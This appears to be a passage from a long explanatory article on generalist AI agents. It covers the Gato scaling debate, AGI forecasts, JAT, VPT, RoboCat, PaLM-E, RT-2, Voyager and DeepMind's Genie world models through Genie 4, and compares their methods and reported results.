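A writer at The Next Web compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 different games, rather than one game you can play in 600 ways. He saw it as a bundle of narrow models and found nothing in DeepMind's paper to suggest progress towards general AI. On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who had worked on Gato, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

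De Freitas's list of remaining problems went beyond making the network bigger. It included safety, efficiency, faster output, better memory, more kinds of data and "innovative data". He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that philosophy about symbols was unnecessary. His claim is hard to test, because a new kind of memory could count either as scaling or as the missing idea his critics were asking for.

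The remark about symbols was probably aimed at people like Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants AI to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He granted that Gato could combine text, images and actions in ways no earlier system had, but thought it was still unreliable and made errors that no healthy child would make. He pointed out that researchers had already increased models from millions of parameters to trillions, and that the same kinds of error remained. He argued that success on some problems does not guarantee that the same method will solve the rest.

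Many of Marcus's examples came from other systems. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue one, and Flamingo, DeepMind's model for discussing images, gave confused answers about a picture. These failures are evidence about large neural networks in 2022, but not much evidence about Gato's ability to act. Marcus also quotes a criticism that fits Gato's results better. Murray Shanahan of DeepMind saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalisation.

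Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a different position from both men. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, he agreed that AI was missing some "fundamental concepts" but did not claim to know what they were. He said a few others believed symbol manipulation was necessary, an allusion to his long-running argument with Marcus.

The console comparison is too harsh, because Gato's training helped it learn blue-on-green stacking, while a console's existing games don't help it learn a new one. But De Freitas's claim went well beyond the evidence from Gato. DeepMind had shown that larger versions did better on familiar tasks, and had found little transfer between distant ones. The experiments didn't test whether a bigger network would show more transfer, though that was a reasonable prediction.

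Marcus later complained that de Freitas never answered his objections, but admitted that bigger models had continued to do more impressive things. By the time he returned to the tweet in Fortune (2025), most of the argument was about language models, and he estimated that companies had put around half a trillion dollars into the idea that more data and more chips would produce AGI.

Forecasts for general AI moved earlier during this period, but it is hard to say how much Gato contributed. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the community's expected date for "weak" general AI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. To qualify, according to The Decoder, a single system would have to do things such as solve the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

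One participant wrote in an online discussion that Gato had moved their estimate from 2034 to 2026. They had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, and Gato did that. This is a good reason to change a forecast on this question, but it has less to do with how soon AI could do most human work.

The community's forecast date had also shifted widely before Gato, from 2050 in early 2020 to about 2032 that August and 2047 in October 2021. DALL-E 2, Flamingo and Google's large language model PaLM came out in the weeks before Gato, so they may explain much of the later drop. The forecast of January 2026 proved too early. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for the same event.

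### An open version

DeepMind did not release Gato's parameters or its full training data, so other researchers could not examine it directly. The closest open reproduction came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several French universities and research institutes. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) presented the model, JAT, in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* and released it with its code, its data and the expert agents whose recordings it was trained on.

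JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's parameters, and its training took about nine days on eight V100 graphics processors, a modest amount of computing for a project like this. When recordings are converted into sequences, Gato spreads each image over many tokens, while JAT uses only two positions per timestep, one for the whole observation and one for the action. JAT's context therefore covers 19 times as many timesteps as Gato's in Atari, and more than 25 times as many in Meta-World.

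Across its control tasks, JAT reached 65.8% of expert level, by an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. It beat the average human in 21 Atari games, close to Gato's 23. Gallouédec and colleagues also compared simple averages in the three domains that the two agents share:

| Domain | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| BabyAI | 93.2% | 86.2% |
| Meta-World | 87.0% | 62.8% |

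These figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different experts, and Gallouédec and colleagues had to estimate the random scores that mark 0%. JAT also ran without a demonstration as a prompt, which may have lowered its scores in Meta-World, where observations and actions have the same format in every task. It never learned the basketball task, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it sometimes could not identify the task.

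Still, a small team was able to build JAT from public data, with much the same range of skills as Gato and about the same strength on Atari. JAT also had the same weakness in language. When Gallouédec and colleagues gave it the words "My favorite book is", it continued with "a book by the author of the book".

The quality of the teachers again limited the agent's performance. JAT's expert for the Atari game Asterix scored about 3,700 points, while a stronger RL agent called R2D2 had scored 999,153. A perfect copy of JAT's expert would reach 100% on the chart, but its score would be about 270 times lower than R2D2's.

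JAT also helped to answer a question that Gato's developers had left open. Gato gets no credit for predicting observations, so Gallouédec and colleagues tried adding that to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$ is the error in predicting observations, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the error in predicting actions, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. On six tasks, the average score rose from 94.5% with no observation prediction to 99.1% with $\kappa$ at 0.005. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, predicting observations seemed to interfere with learning to act. The test was small and the agent could already do the tasks well, but the result suggests that giving observation prediction a small weight can improve an agent trained by imitation.

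JAT left open whether skills transfer between distant domains. It learned BabyAI's tasks very quickly, and Gallouédec and colleagues guessed that this was because the tasks resemble one another, but did not test this. In early 2024 they wrote that they knew of no work demonstrating generalisation across domains in agents of this kind.

DeepMind reused Gato's design in RoboCat, an agent for several kinds of robot arm, but other groups soon began to build agents on models that had already learned from text, images or video. One reason was the resources needed to train policies like Gato from random weights. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025), in *Making Universal Policies Universal*, identified this as a bottleneck, though they still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of control tasks.

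## Agents begin to use video and language pretraining, 2022 to 2023

Language models learn from the large amount of text on the web. Gato's developers noted that no dataset of that size existed for control. The web has a huge amount of video of people playing games and using software, but Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that most of it doesn't come with a record of their actions.

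OpenAI tried to infer the key presses missing from videos of Minecraft. DeepMind had robots record more of their own practice as training data. Google's robotics researchers started with models already trained on web text and images, and the Voyager project used a language model to write programs that play Minecraft.

### Working out the keys from the video

Minecraft players start with nothing and gather wood, then stone, then iron to make better tools. Baker and colleagues, an OpenAI team that included Jeff Clune, paid people to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the player's action at each frame of a video clip.

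This is easier than learning to play. A policy has only the frames up to the present, while the inverse dynamics model also has the later ones:

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t, \ldots, o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $T$ is the last frame of the clip. If the inventory opens between one frame and the next, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key. The inverse dynamics model can infer this without modeling the player's intent, but a policy has to predict the key press before the inventory appears. On new recordings, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

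The team searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. Filtering out clips that came from other game modes or showed a streamer's face in the corner left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled these with guessed actions, which a policy with 500 million parameters learned to reproduce by behaviour cloning. Clune had suggested in 2019 that agents could imitate people in YouTube videos, and VPT carried out that idea on a large scale. Paying people to record as much play would have cost millions of dollars. In a later test, an inverse dynamics model trained on 100 hours of paid play, which cost about $2,000, was nearly as useful as the one trained on 1,962 hours.

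The cloned policy could chop down trees, turn logs into planks and occasionally make a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made about one table every five hours of play, while the paid players made more than five an hour. Smaller test policies made tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

Baker and colleagues then used RL to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Skilled players usually take more than 20 minutes. The agent earned some reward for each item along the way, such as logs, a furnace or an iron ingot, and practised for about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 22 years of play.

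| Starting point for RL | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and never collected logs reliably |
| Policy cloned from all the video | Reward of about 13. Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| The same policy, first fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Reward of 25. Made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

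People given the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%.

The agent that started from random weights had almost no chance of finding its first reward. Breaking a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, at 20 actions a second. If a random policy attacks half the time, the chance of 60 in a row is $(1/2)^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$.

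RL could erase the agent's pretrained skills before they became useful. Some of the videos showed players smelting iron, but the agent could get no reward for smelting it until it had learned to find it. The team therefore penalised the agent when its action probabilities moved too far from the original policy's, much as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

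This is a fairly direct test of the forecast's first claim, that learning starts from random weights. With the same game and rewards, the agent that started from random weights did much worse. But the test covers only one game with one very demanding set of controls, and OpenAI didn't start that agent on easier tasks. A better curriculum might have helped, as it had in XLand.

Behaviour cloning alone never got the Minecraft agent beyond stone tools, even after more fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning got it to diamonds.

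VPT's policy takes in only past frames, so users can't tell it what to do. In early experiments, the team added the speech from the videos as an input, but this made the agent only "weakly steerable".

### RoboCat's practice cycle

There is no comparable supply of video for robot arms. For *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind instead had its robots produce some of their own training data. RoboCat has the same size and basic design as Gato, but it was trained only on data from real and simulated robot arms. It takes its goal from a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl.

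Because RoboCat takes its goals as images, its developers can train it on failed attempts. If the arm drops the apple beside the bowl instead of in it, they can use the last frame of the recording as the goal. The attempt then becomes a good example of a different task, putting the apple beside the bowl.

To teach RoboCat a new task, a person records 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by controlling the arm remotely. The developers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on these demonstrations, and the copy practises the task on real robots. A separate network, trained on human judgements, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. The robot can often reset the objects between attempts by performing the reverse task, such as removing a gear it has just placed on a peg, so a person doesn't have to. The developers then add all the new recordings to the training data and train a new RoboCat. They completed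 one round of this cycle.

The final RoboCat trained on 240 tasks, and its developers fine-tuned it on 13 more. One of the 13 used a robot with a three-fingered hand that RoboCat had never controlled. It could lift a gear with this hand in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and in 86% after 1,000. Fitting wooden shapes into a toddler's toy was much harder, and RoboCat succeeded in only 13% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations.

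A version of RoboCat trained on fewer tasks also learned to stack a blue object on a green one, the task that Gato's developers had used to test fine-tuning. Given the same demonstrations, RoboCat succeeded 88% of the time and Gato 60%. On stacking tasks that both agents had trained on, RoboCat averaged 80% and Gato 78%. Replacing Gato's games and text with more robot data therefore seems to have helped mainly with learning new tasks.

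Bousmalis and colleagues also tested whether a good pretrained vision network could do the same job. They tried 59 networks in simulation, chose the best two, and fine-tuned them on each new task. Both had been pretrained on a large collection of captioned images, but not on robot control. They did very poorly with 1,000 demonstrations, while RoboCat did well with 500. For delicate work like this, training on other robot tasks helped more than pretraining on images.

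### PaLM-E writes plans

Google's PaLM-E started from PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion parameters. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, explain how they added images to its input. As in Gato, a network turns each image into lists of numbers of the same length as those that represent words. These lists, called embeddings, go among the words of a sentence:

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \gamma(w_i) & \text{if position } i \text{ holds a piece of text} \\ \phi(O)_i & \text{if it holds part of an observation} \end{cases}$$

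Here $\gamma$ turns the text $w_i$ into an embedding, and $\phi$ does the same for the observation $O$.

PaLM-E writes plans in ordinary words and doesn't control the robot's joints. If someone says they have spilled a drink, it might write "find a sponge" as the first step. A separate policy carries out that step, and PaLM-E gets a new image and writes the next step, so it can change the plan if something goes wrong.

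One experiment with PaLM-E isolates the value of language pretraining quite well. Driess and colleagues trained the model to plan how a simulated robot should grasp and stack blocks. They gave it the blocks' positions and other properties as numbers, so it did not have to recognise them in images. Training scenes had three to five blocks. On test scenes with the same number of blocks, the versions with and without a pretrained language model both succeeded about 96% of the time. With eight blocks, the pretrained version planned 89.3% of the stacking tasks correctly, compared with 6.7% for the version without pretraining.

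In another experiment, PaLM-E planned from images and had only 320 examples of each planning task. It succeeded about 32% of the time when trained only on data from the robot being tested, and about 74% when web images, text and data from two other robots were added. Driess and colleagues call this positive transfer and contrast it with Gato. But they added the web data and the other robots' data together, so it is unclear which helped.

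The best result, about 79%, came from a different image network that divides a scene into separate objects. The language model it was paired with was pretrained, but the network itself had no large-scale image pretraining, so a well-chosen scene representation could still make up for a large shortage of image data.

### RT-1, RT-2 and the vision-language-action model

PaLM-E needed another policy to move the robot. In Google's kitchen experiments, this was RT-1, a small network with 35 million parameters. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained RT-1 by behaviour cloning on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in office kitchens. RT-1 takes in six camera images and a written instruction, and chooses an action three times a second.

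RT-1 carried out 97% of familiar instructions and 76% of new ones, which combined verbs and objects that had appeared separately in training. A network with Gato's design, trained on the same demonstrations, carried out 65% and 52%. But the team had shrunk that network to 37 million parameters because the full-sized Gato took 1.9 seconds to choose each action. RT-1 also benefited from pretraining, since it began with a ready-made sentence encoder and an image network trained on labelled photographs.

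Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a single large model, RT-2, to both understand instructions and move a robot arm. They called this kind of system a vision-language-action model. One version started from PaLM-E and another from PaLI-X, a Google model that answers questions about images.

RT-2 writes its action at each step as a string of text, such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first number signals whether to end the task. The next three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three more set how it rotates, and the last sets how far it opens or closes. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins. If the gripper could move up to 5 cm either way in one step, each bin would cover about 0.4 mm. The PaLI-X version could represent the bins with its existing tokens for whole numbers up to 1,000. For the PaLM-E version, the team reassigned the model's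 256 least-used tokens to the bins.

RT-2's training data combined RT-1's demonstrations with the web images and text used to train the original models. Including the older data, which the team called co-fine-tuning, helped the model retain what it had already learned. During robot tasks, RT-2 could output only tokens that stood for valid actions.

Google compared the models in about 6,000 trials. Some tests used new objects, kitchen surfaces or rooms. Others used ideas that never appeared in the robot data, with instructions such as "move banana near the sum of two plus one" or "move coke can to taylor swift", where the robot had to find her picture.

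| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X | RT-2 from PaLM-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects, easy | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| New objects, hard | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Average for new objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| New symbols | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people | 20% | 53% | 43% |

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, but about twice as good in new conditions. The individual scores are probably noisy, since the team ran each of these instructions only one to five times and RT-1 did better on difficult objects than on easy ones. The PaLM-E version may have had a small advantage, because its earlier training included robot images similar to some of the test scenes. The PaLI-X version didn't have this advantage and did just as well on average.

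Brohan and colleagues also trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before each action. Given "I'm hungry", it could write that it would pick up a chocolate bar, then output the numbers that encoded the movement. It could also choose a rock as an improvised hammer. The team reported these as examples and did not measure how often they worked.

RT-2 learned no new movements from the web, so it could not wipe with a towel, fold a towel or use a tool if its robot data did not include that movement. In another test setting, it correctly moved to a pen but pushed it off the table, because the pen rolled, unlike the blocks in its training data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, had to run on remote computers and could choose only one to three actions a second.

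### Voyager writes its own skills

*Voyager* (2023) relies more than RT-2 on a language model's existing knowledge. Its agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to explore Minecraft without changing the model's weights, and stores everything it learns as code.

The language model has three jobs, which *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes as three agents. The first picks a task based on things like nearby blocks and the inventory. The second writes a JavaScript program to carry it out, using Mineflayer, a set of ready-made commands for controlling a Minecraft character. The third checks the result. If the character had too little iron to make a sword, or the program tried to make a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, the second agent gets this feedback and tries again. Programs that work go into a library, and later programs can reuse them.

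Voyager could take its library into a new Minecraft world and use it to solve new tasks, while competing methods struggled. This way of learning is quite different from the forecast, in which an agent would adjust its weights to earn more reward. But Voyager had two large advantages. GPT-4's training text presumably included a great deal about Minecraft, so the experiment is little evidence of how Voyager would do in a game that nobody has written about. Mineflayer also removes most of the difficulty of the controls, because it has a single command for digging up a block, while VPT's agent had to choose "attack" 60 times in a row to break a log.

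A later Minecraft project gives a rough idea of how much ready-made code can help. A program using the skill library in *Odyssey* (2024) obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of attempts, while VPT's best agent, which used a mouse and keyboard, did so in almost 20%.

### Recognising a towel and folding it

RT-2 gives the best evidence that pretrained knowledge helped agents handle new objects and words more than training on a variety of control tasks did. It used the same robot demonstrations as RT-1, so extra robot practice can't explain why it handled them better. However, its largest version was also more than 1,500 times bigger than RT-1, so size may explain some of the improvement.

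To separate the effects of size and pretraining, Brohan and colleagues trained a version with 5 billion parameters in three ways. Its average success rate in new conditions was 9% when it started from random weights, 42% when they fine-tuned a pretrained model on robot data alone, and 44% when they fine-tuned it on both robot and web data. For the 55-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning on robot data alone gave 52% and including web data gave 63%. They didn't train the larger model from random weights.

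The jump from 9% to 44% probably exaggerates the benefit of pretraining. Five billion parameters are a lot to train on 130,000 demonstrations, and the much smaller RT-1 reached 32% on the same kinds of test. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher than RT-1, and the larger model scored about 30 points higher. RT-1 had some pretraining too, so this comparison doesn't include a small network trained entirely from scratch.

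The type of pretraining also mattered. The RT-2 team tested RT-1's design with two image networks that other researchers had pretrained for robotics, and the resulting policies had average success rates of only 12% and 10% in new conditions. These results and RoboCat's easy win over pretrained vision networks suggest that good image features are not enough. RT-2 instead used a whole model that could already connect images with language.

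More varied robot data also helped with new objects. When Brohan and colleagues added simulation data to RT-1's training, its success with real versions of objects it had seen only in simulation rose from 23% to 87%. Adding 209,000 recordings from a different type of arm raised its success at picking objects out of a bin from 22% to 39%. Both gains required robot data for those objects or that setting, whereas RT-2 could move a can towards Taylor Swift's picture without anyone first recording a robot doing so.

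Pretrained knowledge therefore helped more with new words and objects missing from the robot data than with movement, which still depended on demonstrations. RoboCat's results suggest that experience with many robot tasks makes new ones easier to learn. None of these experiments varied the web data and the robot data separately in the same large model, so they can't show how much each contributed. Google's researchers kept working on both, and according to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), the next project in the series combined 60 robot datasets from 22 kinds of arm.

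## Genie, 2024 to 2026: playable worlds learned from video

In 2022 Jack Parker-Holder was training general RL agents in simulated environments at DeepMind. He helped build AdA, an agent whose world, XLand, contained only what DeepMind's staff had designed. In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an interview from August 2025, he recalls that his team lacked environments rich and varied enough for the generality AGI would require. This led them to what he calls the "crazy idea" of training a world model to generate environments. Language models and image generators were improving quickly, and he expected video to come next, followed by video that a person or an agent could control.

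Google DeepMind (2024) gave the same reason when it announced Genie 2, saying that the supply of rich training environments had traditionally limited general agents.

Researchers usually train a world model on recordings that include the player's actions, which web video lacks. OpenAI's VPT had supplied the missing actions for Minecraft videos using keypresses recorded from paid players, but that method works for one game with known controls. For Genie, Parker-Holder's team wanted to use hundreds of games with different controls, and had no recorded keypresses for any of them. They instead had the model learn a single set of controls that would work in all the games.

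### The three networks in Genie 1

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that turns a single picture into something like a 2D platform game, where a character runs and jumps between ledges. Each time the player chooses one of eight numbered actions, the model draws the next frame. The model consists of three networks.

The video tokenizer compresses each frame into whole numbers. It cuts the frame into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and describes each patch with a list of 32 numbers. It then replaces the list with the nearest entry in a codebook of 1,024 lists and keeps only that entry's number:

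$$z = \arg\min_k \lVert e - c_k \rVert$$

Here $e$ is the list for the patch, $c_k$ is entry $k$ in the codebook, and $z$ is the token. A decoder redraws the video from the tokens, and training adjusts the codebook and the rest of the network to make the redrawn video accurate. Genie's training frames are 160 by 90 pixels, and each becomes about 920 tokens. The tokenizer also uses earlier frames, so a token can carry some information about movement.

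The latent action model works out what changed between one frame and the next. It has an encoder, $E$, which sees the frames so far and also the next one, and a decoder, $D$, which has to predict the next frame without seeing it:

$$\tilde{a}_t = E(x_1, \ldots, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = D(x_1, \ldots, x_t, \tilde{a}_1, \ldots, \tilde{a}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame at time $t$, and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the decoder's prediction. The latent action $\tilde{a}_t$ is also a codebook entry, but its codebook has only eight entries. The decoder can get information about the next frame only through this latent action.

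The dynamics model generates the game. It takes the tokens of the frames so far, along with the latent actions, and predicts the tokens of the next frame:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_1, \ldots, z_t, \tilde{a}_1, \ldots, \tilde{a}_t)$$

During training, Genie hides at least half of the frame tokens at random, and its dynamics model learns to fill them in. To generate a new frame, the model starts with all of that frame's tokens hidden and fills them in over 25 rounds, using the tokens from earlier rounds to help predict the rest.

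Processing video with a transformer takes a lot of computation because, in the usual design, every token attends to every other token. Sixteen frames of 920 tokens would give about 217 million pairs. In Genie, a token attends to the other tokens in its own frame, then to those at the same position in other frames. This reduces the total to about 14 million pairs, and the largest part of the computation grows in proportion to the number of frames instead of its square.

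### From one frame to the next

Suppose a training clip shows a fox standing on a ledge in frame 7. In frame 8, a tenth of a second later, the fox is five pixels farther right.

The tokenizer turns each frame into about 920 tokens. The latent action model compares the original pixels and gives the change a code, say 3. The dynamics model receives the tokens for frames 1 to 7 and code 3, and predicts the tokens for frame 8. If it leaves the fox where it was, its loss goes up, so over many clips it learns that code 3 usually means the character moves right.

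The latent action model is trained without action labels, but its small codebook encourages it to use codes for the player's moves, such as code 3 for "right". From frames 1 to 7, the decoder can draw the ledge and the background, and even continue the path of a falling rock. It can't predict from those frames whether the player is about to press right or jump. With eight codes, the encoder can send only 3 bits of information about the next frame, which is made up of 43,200 colour values. Those bits are most useful when they carry something that matters for the picture and that the decoder could not have predicted, which in a platform game is often the player's move.

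With an enormous codebook, the encoder could give almost every new frame its own code, and the decoder could learn to draw the frame from that code alone. The predictions might be excellent, but a code that stood for one picture would be useless as a control in another game. Bruce and colleagues found that extra codes helped but made the model harder for people and agents to play.

The small codebook doesn't guarantee that the codes represent the player's actions. Some of the 3 bits could instead encode other things that are hard to predict, such as an enemy's random movements or a sudden camera cut. Bruce and colleagues therefore applied the same code several times to different starting pictures. In the examples they show, the codes kept their meanings, which include left, right, jump and do nothing.

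After training, Genie uses only the eight codes from the latent action model. The player supplies a picture and picks one of the codes by number, from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into an image. A new player has to try each number to find out what it does.

### Data, size and control

Bruce and colleagues searched the web for videos whose titles mentioned platform games and cut them into 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours. Many clips were poor, with menus or a streamer's face on the screen. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand and trained a small network to filter the rest, which left 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours. In a test, a smaller model generated better video when trained on the filtered set than on the full set, which was about eight times larger.

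The final model has 10.7 billion parameters, of which 10.1 billion are in the dynamics model. Training the dynamics model took about $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, roughly 18 times the estimate for Gato. The team first trained seven smaller dynamics models, from about 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each increase in size lowered the training loss.

The quality of the picture says little about whether the player controls it, so the team measured control separately. They took a real clip and had Genie regenerate it twice, once with the latent actions inferred from that clip and once with random ones:

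$$\Delta_t \text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t)$$

PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely a generated frame matches the real one. Here $x_t$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}_t$ is the frame generated with the inferred actions, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is the frame generated with random actions. The score would be about zero if the codes made no difference. A version with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 at the fourth frame, so random actions made the squared error about 55% larger. The score fell to 1.33 when the latent action model worked from tokens instead of pixels, probably because the tokenizer had discarded some details of movement.

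This measure shows that the codes affect the picture, but it doesn't show that they match the buttons the original players pressed. It also averages over the whole frame, so a small character that responds perfectly may add little to the score.

Genie could start from pictures unlike its training videos, including photographs and children's drawings. It also learned parallax, in which the foreground moves faster than the background. A separate model with 2.5 billion parameters was trained on videos of robot arms, including the demonstrations used to train Google's RT-1, but without their recorded actions. It learned codes for moving the arm up, down and left, and could show a bag of chips changing shape when the arm pressed on it.

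The first Genie produced about one frame a second, far too slow for normal play, although its training videos ran at ten. Its memory covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. If the player's character left a ledge and returned two seconds of game time later, Genie had no record of what the ledge had looked like. Bruce and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that the model can also "hallucinate unrealistic futures".

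### Learning CoinRun without seeing the buttons

Bruce and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game from the Procgen set, to test whether latent actions could help an agent. They asked whether a new policy could learn from videos of an expert agent playing the game, using only the images.

The Genie team first ran the expert videos through the latent action model, without training it further, to label every step with one of its eight codes. They then trained a policy by behaviour cloning to predict the expert's code from the screen. Because CoinRun needs real button presses, the team used a small number of expert steps with known buttons to list which real actions went with each code. During play, the policy chooses a code and the program looks up a real action from that code's list.

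With as few as 200 labelled steps for building the lookup list, the policy that used latent actions solved as many levels as a comparison policy trained on the expert's real actions. The list matches each latent action code to a real action regardless of what is on the screen, so it could not have worked if code 3 meant "right" in one level and "jump" in the next.

VPT had needed far more labelled play, around 100 hours even in the version that used less. But Minecraft's keyboard and mouse controls are much more complicated than CoinRun's, so the two figures don't show that latent actions are thousands of times more efficient. CoinRun was almost certainly absent from Genie's training videos, but all of those videos showed games of the same genre. The policy also still needed videos of expert play, which came from another RL agent.

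The policy learned from recordings of the real CoinRun and then played the real game, so it never practised in a world that Genie had generated. The experiment is good evidence that latent actions can make unlabelled video useful for training, but it doesn't test whether agents can learn in generated worlds, which was the idea that motivated the project.

DeepMind released neither the model's weights nor its training videos, but it published instructions for a small version that can be trained on one graphics processor in under a week, using 10 million steps of random play in the game CoinRun. In 2024 Kazemi, Savov and colleagues released GenieRedux, an open implementation based on the paper, and repeated this experiment. They found that an agent playing at random explores too little of the game to provide good training data. When a trained agent collected the data instead, picture quality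 and control improved.

The best version, GenieRedux-G, received the agent's real actions and did not have to infer them, so its results support the rest of Genie's design more than they support latent actions. The results also suggest that using such models to train agents is slightly circular, since the model of the game was better when a competent agent already existed.

### Genie 2 and Genie 3

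DeepMind announced Genie 2 in December 2024. DeepMind had trained it on a larger set of videos, covering both 2D and 3D environments. It could produce smoke, water, mirrors and falling objects from a single starting image, the only kind of prompt it accepted. Parker-Holder says that it showed the first signs of memory but did not run in real time, that its pictures were worse than those of the best video generators, and that its worlds typically lost coherence after about 20 seconds.

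For the next version, Parker-Holder worked with Shlomi Fruchter, who had co-led Google's video generator Veo 2 and worked on GameNGen, a model that simulated the shooting game Doom in real time. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a model that builds a world from a written description and runs at 720p and 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. It generates about 1,500 times as many pixels per second as the first Genie did at its original resolution.

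The player can move around the world and change it by typing, for instance to make it rain or add an animal. Google calls these changes "promptable world events". Researchers can also use them to add an unexpected event to an agent's task without building a new environment.

At launch, Genie 3 accepted only text, so a user could not turn a photograph or a game screenshot into a world, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that agents had only a narrow range of actions, that the model handled interactions between several agents poorly, and that writing inside the world was usually garbled unless the prompt included the words. Parker-Holder adds that busy scenes worked less well because movement tended to decrease.

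That last fault could be serious for training agents, because a world where things slow down when a lot is happening would be easier than the real one in the situations where an agent most needs practice.

### Project Genie and Genie 4

At first, only a small group of researchers and creators could use Genie 3. In January 2026 Google opened it to adult subscribers of its AI Ultra plan in the United States through a web app called Project Genie. Google's *Project Genie* describes the app as an experimental prototype for creating, exploring and remixing worlds. The app ran an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, before the world model, so users could start from text or an image, adjust a preview of the scene, and choose a first- or third-person view. The first version left out the promptable events that DeepMind had shown in August 2025.

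Project Genie ran at about 720p and 20 to 24 frames a second, and stopped each session after 60 seconds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Rolls Out Project Genie to AI Ultra Subscribers*. DeepMind said it capped sessions because generating a world in real time takes a lot of computation and each session occupies its own hardware.

DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, with access limited at first to a small group of testers. It accepts text and images. Users move with a keyboard and mouse and can type changes to the scene as they go. It is the first Genie to generate sound, including speech, so a user can talk to a character and get a reply. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the company's Gemini Omni model helps make the world look and behave realistically, and other Gemini models help keep it coherent.

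A language model can also direct the action. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) explains that Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, divides a task into steps, checks whether each step has happened, and changes the plan if the user interferes. gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) calls Gemini 3.8 Flash the "underlying engine", which is misleading if Gemini only guides the action and Genie 4 generates the pictures.

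| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image | Image | Text at launch, images added through Project Genie | Text and images |
| Resolution | 160 by 90 | Below 720p | 720p | Not published |
| Speed | About 1 frame a second | Slower than real time | 24 frames a second | Real time, frame rate not published |
| Controls | Eight latent actions | Keyboard and mouse | Movement, typed events | Keyboard, mouse, typed changes |
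| Sound | No | No | No | Yes |

DeepMind has become much less open about how these models work. The Genie 1 paper gives the number of layers in each network and the number of training steps. For the later models, DeepMind has published announcements and demonstrations but no parameter counts or full description of the training data. It hasn't said whether Genie 3 or Genie 4 still learns latent actions, or how it connects what the model learned from video to a keyboard and mouse. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much of the progress came from larger models and how much from better data or a new design.

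### Memory, coherence and time limits

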